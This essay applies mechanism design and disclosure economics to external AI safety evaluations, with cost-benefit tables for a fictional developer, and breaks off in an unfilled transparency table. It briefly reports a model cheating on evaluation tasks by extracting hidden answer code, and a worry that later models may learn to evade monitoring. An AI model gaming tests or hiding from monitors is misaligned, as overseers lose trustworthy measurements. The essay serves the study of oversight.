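# Designing safety evaluation interfaces that AI developers have incentives to support

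## What passes between an AI developer and an outside assessor

In an external evaluation, people whom an AI developer does not employ examine the developer or one of its systems. The developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, and the outside assessor may be a nonprofit, a government institute or a commercial firm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has supported such work since it launched GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit assessor funded by donations, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with.

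Much of the evidence about a model's dangers is held by the company that developed it, and some of it has to stay confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details could help malicious actors and that others, such as figures on computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. But the company has an interest in how its own product is judged, so the public has reason to want an assessment from outsiders who are given access to that evidence.

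The evaluation interface is the technical access, contract terms and procedures through which the assessor works. Standards for it are new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

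### From request to report

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that followed the usual sequence. Such an evaluation starts with scoping, when the developer and assessor agree on what the assessor will try to find out. METR focused on the model's capabilities and mostly set aside alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended), because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models.

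Some questions call for assessors to review a developer's experiment rather than run their own. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be dangerous. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked assessors to criticise the method over several weeks. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

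Time is usually short because the developer wants to release the model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, describes how it dealt with this in its first year of testing. It prepared and approved its experiments and a draft of the report before it began testing the model. It planned to start with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including the write-up, and to add up to several weeks of work by human experts only where those tests found something worrying.

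METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. In the sample clauses that OpenAI has published from its agreements with assessors, confidential information includes every unreleased model and its outputs, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. The assessor may publish non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve in writing any research that draws on confidential material. One clause ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, which the assessor must keep for as long as they remain trade secrets.

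OpenAI then gave METR access to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. METR received the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual guardrails. It also received the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Assessors sometimes start earlier. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that assessors of its o3 model had worked with early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates.

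Assessors maintain secrecy on their side through their own internal rules. METR (2026) reports that its staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and that only the researchers on that evaluation may see what the model writes.

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding the suspect attempts gave an estimate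 of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had chosen to share, and concluded from them that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. The two sides informally understood that the reviewers would check for leaked secrets and not change the conclusions, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But METR also warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding was not tested much, because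 METR's findings on catastrophic risk were broadly reassuring.

### What each side hands over

The developer provides model access, documents and staff time. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. For a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. UK AISI also wants regular technical talks with the developer's own testers, since they have the most experience drawing out what the model can do.

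The assessor gives the developer its findings, often before the public sees them. METR (2026) published its original review of the Anthropic report and an update that anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make, with an appendix on the differences.

When an assessor tests a model through the developer's API, the test questions also pass to equipment the developer controls. If the developer keeps them, they may end up in the training data for its next model, deliberately or by accident, and a good score will then mean little. UK AISI therefore seeks non-logging guarantees, which are promises not to keep the test traffic, and tries to share enough about its methods to earn trust without revealing all of them.

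### Evaluation, verification and auditing

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four terms that people use loosely. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment means evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

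In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI stated that the model did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR evaluated the model and concluded in its summary only that it did not reach "Critical", the level above, so METR's report did not verify OpenAI's claim. METR came closer to verification with the Anthropic risk report, where it examined an argument the company had already written down.

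Full audits are still mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and think the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### How deep the access goes

With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. METR's access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, considered by itself, was black-box. Deeper access can also include the model's chain of thought, the ability to retrain it, or records of how staff use it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company.

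In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October 2026. People can disagree about what the label covers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI's version was much narrower than the one its chief executive had promised.

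The depth of an assessor's access matters because a well-behaved model and a model that hides its misbehaviour can look the same from outside. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed. It warned that later models that seemed better behaved might only have learned to evade the monitoring, and that a traditional pre-release test could not determine whether they had.

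### What each party wants and fears

A developer wants people to believe what it says. According to Brundage and colleagues, a credible audit can give it early warning of flaws that would otherwise cause costly incidents, the trust of corporate and government customers, an advantage in procurement, and possibly evidence for use in court. The developer wants all this quickly, because a model held back until a report is finished earns nothing.

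A developer's main fear is that proprietary information will leak. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried about embedded staff carrying such information to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the assessors at work. The underlying difficulty, according to one of Reuters' sources, is that a company's most valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information an assessor needs to judge risk. Developers also worry about liability, because a written finding that a safeguard failed might help a plaintiff show that the developer knew about the failure.

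An assessor wants evidence, the freedom to report it, and an invitation back from the developer. Its need for access can compromise it even if it takes no money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on access. METR disclosed in the Frontier Risk Report that, to protect its working relationships, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

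The public and its governments want a verdict they can rely on without seeing the evidence. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory. For such a verdict to be useful, people have to trust the assessor as well as the developer, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some assessors have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. The science may not support the verdict people want, either. In its first year, UK AISI considered the science too immature to certify any system as safe.

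### Mechanism design in plain words

Each of these parties has an ordinary interest, and the developer knows things the others do not. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such situations. Economists in this field take people's interests and private information as fixed, and look for rules under which those people will still produce a desired outcome.

The familiar case is an auction, where the seller does not know what a painting is worth to each bidder. Bidders who expect to pay their own bid will bid less than the painting is worth to them. But if bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the painting is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay.

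In an evaluation, the private information is what the developer knows about its own weaknesses. The terms must leave the developer at least as well off joining as staying out (the participation condition). Once the developer has joined, they must also leave it at least as well off telling the truth as hiding or distorting it (the honesty condition, which economists call incentive compatibility).

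Some invented numbers illustrate the tension between the two. Suppose a developer knows that one of its safeguards is weak. A clean report is worth 10 to it, and a report that describes the weakness and records the repair is worth 6. Staying out of the assessment is worth 0, as is a report that exposes a cover-up. Let *c* be the burden of giving access, in staff time, delay and risk to the developer's secrets, and let *q* be the chance that the assessor misses a hidden weakness. Disclosing the weakness is then worth 6 − *c*, and hiding it is worth 10*q* − *c* on average. The developer takes part and tells the truth if *c* is at most 6 and *q* is at most 0.6.

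| Terms | *c* | *q* | Candour yields | Concealment yields | The developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A questionnaire that nobody checks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 | Join and conceal |
| Tests on the model, with answers from staff | 3 | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | Join and tell the truth |
| Unrestricted access to everything | 12 | 0 | −6 | −12 | Stay out |

Unrestricted access would let an assessor find every weakness, but a developer will refuse to grant it if it expects to lose more than it gains. For example, a developer with nothing to hide would still refuse if it gained 10 from the assessment and lost 12 by granting unrestricted access. The assessor would then find no weaknesses, so asking for unrestricted access can reveal less than asking for limited access.

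The questionnaire fails in a different way, because every developer joins and gets a clean report. A reader who understands the terms therefore learns nothing from a clean report, and the certificate soon stops being worth 10 to anyone. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting market as one of adverse selection, in which careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones without paying for real precautions.

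METR faced this trade-off in its Frontier Risk Report. It let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company had approved the release of any non-public information, and it let companies redact anything they had concerns about. METR got more direct access to non-public information than earlier external evaluations had, and none of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. It is unknown whether they would have stayed under stricter terms. Readers of a report made on these terms also cannot tell from it whether another company started the process and then withdrew.

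The numbers in the table can change with policy. A government that penalised refusal would push the value of staying out below zero, and developers would then accept stricter terms. More usefully for whoever drafts the contract, *c* and *q* need not rise and fall together. Some kinds of access reveal a great deal about risk and little that a competitor could use, and others do the reverse. The drafter therefore has to find the smallest set of terms that will get a developer to cooperate honestly without exposing its proprietary details.

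## Working out what a developer gains and loses by cooperating

The burden *c* in the earlier example lumped together staff time, delay and the risk to secrets. A contract can change each of these separately, so it helps to take them apart, and to do the same for the gains. The participation condition then becomes:

*T* + *F* + *R* ≥ *K* + *pV* + *aD*

- *T* is the gain in trust, meaning the extra sales, investment and goodwill that an outsider's report brings.
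- *F* is the value of learning about flaws early, while they are still cheap to fix.
- *R* is the cost of refusing. It counts as a gain because a developer that joins avoids it.
- *K* is what the developer spends on staff and computing power.
- *p* is the chance that the assessment leaks a secret, and *V* is what the developer would lose if it did.
- *a* is the chance of an adverse finding, and *D* is the cost of the delay or bad publicity that would follow.

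The developer joins if the left side is at least as large as the right. Both *pV* and *aD* are averages, so the formula suits a developer that treats a 1% chance of losing $400 million as equal to a certain loss of $4 million. A more cautious company would give the leak more weight.

### What developers gain

Trust is hard to quantify, but it depends on who does the assessing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, too few people, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A reader who agrees will give Anthropic little credit for a METR report, however good the work, so *T* will be small.

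The evidence on early discovery of flaws is more concrete. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member AI developers, reports that when outsiders repeat a developer's test, they often find errors in how the developer ran it, or scores that vary widely with small changes in wording.

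Some assessments produce much more *F* than *T*. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may still make the models safer, but it gives the public less evidence about their safety.

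A rival's pledge and a public accord can make refusing to cooperate look worse, even without a new law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded assessors with employee-like access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged the same. Mowshowitz says Altman was responding to Anthropic and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Partial cooperation only partly protects a developer from looking bad. When OpenAI offered narrower access than Altman had promised, NPR reported the shortfall.

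Governments could raise *R* much further. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. A developer that refused an audit would then lose the contracts that require one.

### What developers pay

The reported assessments are modest in size. METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff a little over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, plans a larger assessment in which six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, according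 to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The nonprofit research lab Transluce has agreed to six weeks at OpenAI. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

These figures mostly measure the assessor's labour. The developer's staff also have to find documents, answer questions and negotiate terms, and that effort is less visible. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR thanked staff at all four companies for "substantial effort" on a process that had no established template. METR also used a law firm, Neal & Leroy, to help structure and negotiate the agreements. Some of this work is initial set-up, so a second assessment on the same terms should take less work.

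There is more evidence about how leaks could happen than about how often they do. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, part of a project that Google supported. They list seven kinds of security risk, from theft of the model to accidental exposure and stolen login details, and rate how severe each would be under six types of access. These ratings are indicative judgements, so a drafter can use them to rank types of access but not to set a value for *p*. Hurel and colleagues also find that developers restrict access because they worry about these risks, which leaves assessors short of information.

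Anthropic's behaviour gives some idea of *V*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other developers. Since Anthropic accepted such an awkward disclosure, it presumably values the material highly, although outsiders cannot check whether every redaction was necessary.

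The same assessment illustrates *aD*. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Even this criticism of wording brought unwelcome coverage, as did the redactions, which Bot Mutiny put in its headline. A developer that removes evidence to reduce *pV* can therefore increase the harm from bad publicity.

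Delay depends on the findings too. In UK AISI's testing plan, a worrying result in the first fortnight of automated tests leads to another one to two weeks of more manual work, and a worrying result in that second stage can lead to several weeks of intensive testing by experts. A developer whose model raises no concerns waits a fortnight at most, while one whose model does may wait two months before it starts on repairs. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That would reduce the publicity part of *D*, but not the delay to release.

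### Larkfield, a fictional developer

In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkfield is six weeks from releasing a model. Each week of delay would cost it $10 million in lost revenue, and an adverse finding would cost it $10 million in bad publicity.

Larkfield is considering three interfaces. Under black-box testing of the finished model, an adverse finding would delay release by a week. Under a scoped on-site review, evaluators would work in Larkfield's offices and see the records and systems named in the contract. They would find deeper problems, which would take five weeks to fix. Unrestricted access would let evaluators see everything, including the training methods that Larkfield most wants to keep from its rivals.

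| $ million | Black-box testing | Scoped on-site review | Unrestricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (*T*) | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Flaws found early (*F*) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Cost of refusing (*R*) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total gain** | **9** | **24** | **29** |
| Staff and compute (*K*) | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Leaks (*pV*) | 1% × 100 = 1 | 1% × 400 = 4 | 5% × 1,000 = 50 |
| Adverse findings (*aD*) | 10% × 20 = 2 | 30% × 60 = 18 | 40% × 60 = 24 |
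| **Total cost** | **4** | **27** | **86** |
| **Gain minus cost** | **+5** | **−3** | **−57** |

Larkfield accepts black-box testing but refuses unrestricted access and on-site review, for different reasons. Leaks make up most of the loss from unrestricted access but only 4 of the 27 from on-site review, where the main worry is a late and embarrassing release. If Larkfield cited security in refusing both, a drafter who took that at face value would revise the wrong clause for on-site review.

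### Which change brings Larkfield in

The on-site review falls short by only $3 million, so a single change might be enough.

| Change to the on-site review | Gain | Cost | Gain minus cost | Does Larkfield join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | −3 | No |
| Cap the delay at two weeks (*D* falls from 60 to 30) | 24 | 18 | +6 | Yes |
| Narrow the scope to exclude half the secrets (*V* falls from 400 to 200) | 24 | 25 | −1 | No |
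| Raise the cost of refusing (*R* rises from 4 to 10) | 30 | 27 | +3 | Yes |

The cap on delay works best because it limits Larkfield's largest loss. The narrower scope fails even on a generous calculation that leaves *T* and *F* unchanged. In practice, both would probably fall, because assessors find less when they have less access, and readers know this. The cap does put the public at risk, since Larkfield can release the model with a serious flaw if two weeks are not enough to repair it. A sensible contract would therefore exempt the most dangerous findings from the cap, though Larkfield would count that exemption as a loss.

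None of these changes alone would make unrestricted access worthwhile for Larkfield. Even if it could rule out leaks, it would lose 36 and gain 29. Its gain would exceed its loss only with both perfect protection against leaks and the cap on delay, which together would reduce the loss to 24.

So far Larkfield has faced one offer at a time. If it can choose among interfaces, the on-site review has to beat black-box testing as well as refusal. With the two-week cap it does, because the review is worth 6 to Larkfield and black-box testing is worth 5. Raising *R* to 10 is a less reliable way to make Larkfield choose the review. If the public accepts black-box testing as cooperation, Larkfield avoids the penalty for refusing and comes out 11 ahead, against 3 for the on-site review. Larkfield picks the review only if black-box testing no longer counts as cooperation, since black-box testing then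 brings the same penalty as refusing and is worth only 1. Pressure on developers to "work with outside assessors" may therefore produce many shallow assessments unless the people applying it specify how deep the assessments must go.

### Who stays out

Rearranging the formula gives the highest chance of an adverse finding that a developer will tolerate:

*a* ≤ (*T* + *F* + *R* − *K* − *pV*) / *D*

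For the original on-site review, this is (12 + 8 + 4 − 5 − 4) / 60, or 25%. Larkfield puts its own chance at 30%, so it narrowly refuses. A developer that put its chance at 10% would readily join, while one that knew of a serious flaw and put its chance at 80% would firmly refuse.

This is the selection problem in voluntary schemes. Suppose ten developers face Larkfield's gains and costs, except that five have a 10% chance of an adverse finding and five have a 60% chance. Only the first five join. If assessors examined all ten, they would expect 3.5 adverse findings on average. If they examined only the volunteers, they would expect 0.5, a seventh as many. The results would make the industry look safer than it is because the developers most likely to receive adverse findings did not join.

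Better terms can fix some of this. The two-week cap raises the tolerable chance to 50%, which is enough for Larkfield to join but not for the five riskier developers. If *R* also rises from 4 to 7, those five break even and join. Customers might raise *R* that much themselves if they take a developer's silence as bad news, a process called unraveling.

The problem is also less severe when a developer only suspects a flaw. A company that rushed its safety work might put its chance of an adverse finding at 60% without knowing what is wrong. It would value an early warning, and with the two-week cap, it would join if *F* were 11 instead of 8. A company that already knows about the flaw learns nothing when an assessor finds it, so its *F* is lower and it has a stronger reason to refuse. Voluntary schemes are therefore better at attracting careless companies than deliberately deceptive ones.

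How strong this effect is among real developers remains unclear. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which suggests that the leading companies don't routinely refuse to participate. But they joined on lenient terms. METR let companies withdraw silently and tried not to invite striking comparisons between them on capability or safety. Avoiding such comparisons reduced *D* for whichever company would have come out worst and probably made it easier to keep everyone in, but it also made it harder for readers to tell the companies apart.

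### Where the formula is weak

The formula treats a developer as a single decision-maker weighing gains against losses, but companies do not decide that way. Amodei presented embedded assessors as the key step in verifying any commitment to pace AI development. A chief executive who believes this may accept assessors even at a loss to the company. The pledge could also have been good business for a developer that markets itself on safety, and outsiders could not tell the motive from the company's behaviour. Individual employees also affect cooperation. Those who want outside scrutiny can help negotiate it from within. METR notes that someone on Anthropic's staff proposed the exercise in which a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring. Employees who think scrutiny is a waste of time can be slow to answer questions.

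Measurement is a bigger problem. Larkfield refuses the on-site review if the chance of a leak is 1% but would break even at 0.25%, and nobody can estimate such a small probability that precisely. The other two answers are less sensitive to errors in the estimate, since Larkfield would accept black-box testing until the chance of a leak reached 6% and would refuse unrestricted access even if it were zero. So the formula is a fair guide to which interfaces are hopeless and which cost is blocking agreement, but it cannot predict what a developer will do in close cases. Developers also have a reason to exaggerate *V* when they negotiate, since a drafter who believes them will ask for less.

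Assessors also have a participation condition, but it is easy to meet. They gain evidence they could not get elsewhere, standing in their field, and a better chance of being asked back. Transluce accepted terms under which OpenAI decides whether to grant further access and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It called the pilot a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final. A single assessor can reasonably accept a poor deal now in the hope of a better one later, but if several do so, a developer can get most of *T* from a shallow assessment and has little reason to offer more.

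## Predicting what developers will disclose without being made to

If customers think worse of developers that stay silent, developers have a reason to accept an assessment even without government involvement. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much disclosure this suspicion can produce. In the simplest theoretical case, almost every firm discloses everything and no law is needed. Real firms disclose much less, and their reasons for holding back help predict what AI developers will publish voluntarily and what a drafter will have to bargain for.

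### Why silence unravels in theory

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose there are a large number of developers whose safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own quality and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie. The public values each developer at the quality it believes that developer has, and every developer wants the highest possible valuation.

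Suppose that at first nobody publishes. The public knows only the average, so it values every developer at 50. A developer at 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does everyone else above 50. The public can then infer that the silent developers lie between 0 and 50, so it values them at 25. Those between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing too, which lowers the average of the silent developers to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on. After seven rounds, only developers below 0.8 are still silent.

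The rounds are steps in an argument, so a developer that can follow them publishes at once. Suppose developers stay silent when their quality is below *t*. The average quality of the silent developers is then *t*/2, and a developer exactly at *t* must gain as much from silence as from publishing. This requires *t* = *t*/2, so *t* must be zero.

The argument assumes that publishing is free and that the public knows each developer has the information, draws the right conclusion from silence, and agrees on what counts as better. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the field, begins its theoretical issues with the question of why sellers do not all disclose, as the argument predicts they would. Much of the later theory drops one of these assumptions and shows who then stays silent.

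### When publishing has a cost

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, which Zhu's slides *Verrecchia (1983)* set out, a manager who discloses an asset's value reduces it by a "proprietary cost" *c*, usually because competitors can use the information. The manager therefore withholds any value below some threshold.

Among the developers above, one at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it does not. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so everyone below 2*c* stays silent. If *c* is 15, the bottom 30% stay silent and the public values each of them at 15. A developer at 29 would get only 14 by publishing, so it stays silent even though it is nearly twice as good as the public thinks. A developer at 40 publishes and gets 25. Once *c* reaches 50, nobody publishes.

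Costs therefore make silence harder to interpret. The public can't tell the mediocre developer at 29 from the dangerous one at 2, and both can blame the cost of disclosure, though this is the true reason only for the developer at 29. The cost also depends on what is disclosed. A developer gives little away by publishing its rules for users but may give a lot away by describing a training run, so silence about the rules is a worse sign.

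### When the public does not know who has tested

Ronald Dye (1985) kept the assumption that disclosure costs firms nothing, but supposed that some firms have no information and cannot prove this. A firm with bad news can then stay silent, because outsiders cannot distinguish it from a firm with no information.

Let *u* be the share of developers that have not tested their models. The silent group now contains these developers, whose quality averages 50, and the tested developers that are hiding poor results. Setting *t* equal to the average of the whole silent group and solving gives:

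*t* = 100 × √*u* / (1 + √*u*)

If a quarter of developers have not tested, *t* is 33, and every tested developer below that level hides its result. Even with only one untested developer in a hundred, the bottom 9% of tested developers can stay silent.

Cost and doubt also reinforce each other:

| Conditions | Tested developers that stay silent | Value the public puts on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone has tested | Almost none | 0 |
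| Publishing costs 15 | Bottom 30% | 15 |
| A quarter have not tested | Bottom 33% | 33 |
| Publishing costs 15 and a quarter have not tested | Bottom 50% | 35 |

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A law requiring anyone who has test results to publish them can backfire, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985. Suppose that a developer learns its own quality only by testing, and that testing costs money. Without the law, the public assumes that a silent developer has tested and disliked the result, because a developer that never tested can't prove it. The developer therefore tests and publishes to avoid that suspicion.

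Under the law, a law-abiding developer that says nothing cannot have tested, so the public values it at the average, 50. If it tested, it would still be valued at 50 on average but would pay the testing cost of 1, leaving it with 49. It therefore does not test, and the public learns less than it would have without the law.

Steven Shavell (1994) was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In Shavell's model, testing costs some sellers more than others and buyers cannot see these costs, so a seller that discloses nothing may have found the test too expensive. Sellers test too much when they can publish good results and hide bad ones. A duty to disclose removes that option and so reduces testing. Shavell still thought the duty worth imposing on sellers where the information has a practical use.

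A developer that does not test for a safety flaw is unlikely to fix it, so skipped tests matter more here than in an economic model where quality is fixed and testing only helps buyers decide what to pay. A rule that requires developers to publish their test results should therefore also require them to test.

### A certifier without competitors

An outside certifier doesn't guarantee disclosure either. Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) considered a certifier that has no rivals, sets its own fee and chooses how much of what it learns to reveal.

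If the certifier reveals each developer's exact quality, its fee works like Verrecchia's cost, and developers with quality below 2*f* won't pay a fee of *f*. Its most profitable fee is 25, which half the developers pay, so it collects an average of 12.5 per developer in the market. If it instead gives everyone who pays the same certificate, and the public assumes that an uncertified developer is the worst possible, every developer will pay just under 50 to look average. The certifier then collects almost four times as much, and the public learns nothing about which developers are safe. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

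METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so this motive does not apply to it directly. The motive would apply to a commercial auditor with a captive market, which is one reason to decide who pays before making certificates compulsory.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

All of these results assume an audience that reasons correctly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player, the guesser, earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. If Grossman and Milgrom were right, guessers would take silence to mean 1, and senders would show every number above 1.

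Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected guessers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. They hid low numbers because it worked, since many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

If the public makes this kind of error and overvalues silent developers by *b*, the threshold in the earlier arithmetic rises from 2*c* to 2(*c* + *b*). Overvaluing them by 10 points raises the threshold as much as 10 points of extra cost would. With *c* at 15 and *b* at 10, half of all developers stay silent.

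The subjects were students guessing numbers for small sums, and corporate buyers with lawyers may behave differently. Still, the finding about feedback is a bad sign for AI, because customers seldom find out what a silent developer was hiding. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known field evidence comes from restaurants. Inspectors in Los Angeles County already scored restaurants for hygiene, and in 1998 the county introduced window cards that showed the result as an A, B or C. Some cities required restaurants to display the card and others let them choose. In their original 2003 study, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the cards improved hygiene in both groups of cities, with only a small difference between them. This is roughly the result that unraveling predicts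 once there is a standard format. But Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become mandatory.

Their more famous result was that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reanalysed the data and found that the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and illness fell sharply across the whole region in 1998. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on neighbouring southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. They also objected that the original analysis left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella, and that a few outbreaks caused most of the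 admissions, so a short study could easily produce a false positive. Their own improved methods lacked the statistical power to detect even a substantial benefit, so they could not settle whether the cards reduced illness.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They reported a large fall relative to central and northern California, but an insignificant one relative to the rest of southern California. This pattern would appear if a regional outbreak had ended, or if better hygiene had spread to nearby counties, for example through restaurant chains. The 20% figure is therefore too uncertain to use as evidence that disclosure makes people safer.

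That dispute is about whether grades improved health. A later scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, is better evidence of whether firms disclose voluntarily. From October 2011, inspectors arriving unannounced asked the manager whether the restaurant would like a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* reports that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Worse A restaurants and better B restaurants tended to accept a grade to stand out, while many of the best A restaurants declined. The study's preferred explanation is partly countersignalling, in which a firm shows confidence by not trying to prove itself. A famous AI developer could do the same, and its silence would then be a poor guide to its safety.

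Presentation also mattered. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a trial in which the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The city already had the scores, but many customers acted on them only when they saw them while choosing a restaurant.

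### What AI developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a hygiene score for AI developers. Academics at Stanford and other universities have produced it since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one if it discloses enough. The index measures openness, so a company with an unsafe model could still score well.

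Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies. IBM came top with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and not far above the 37 of 2023. Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
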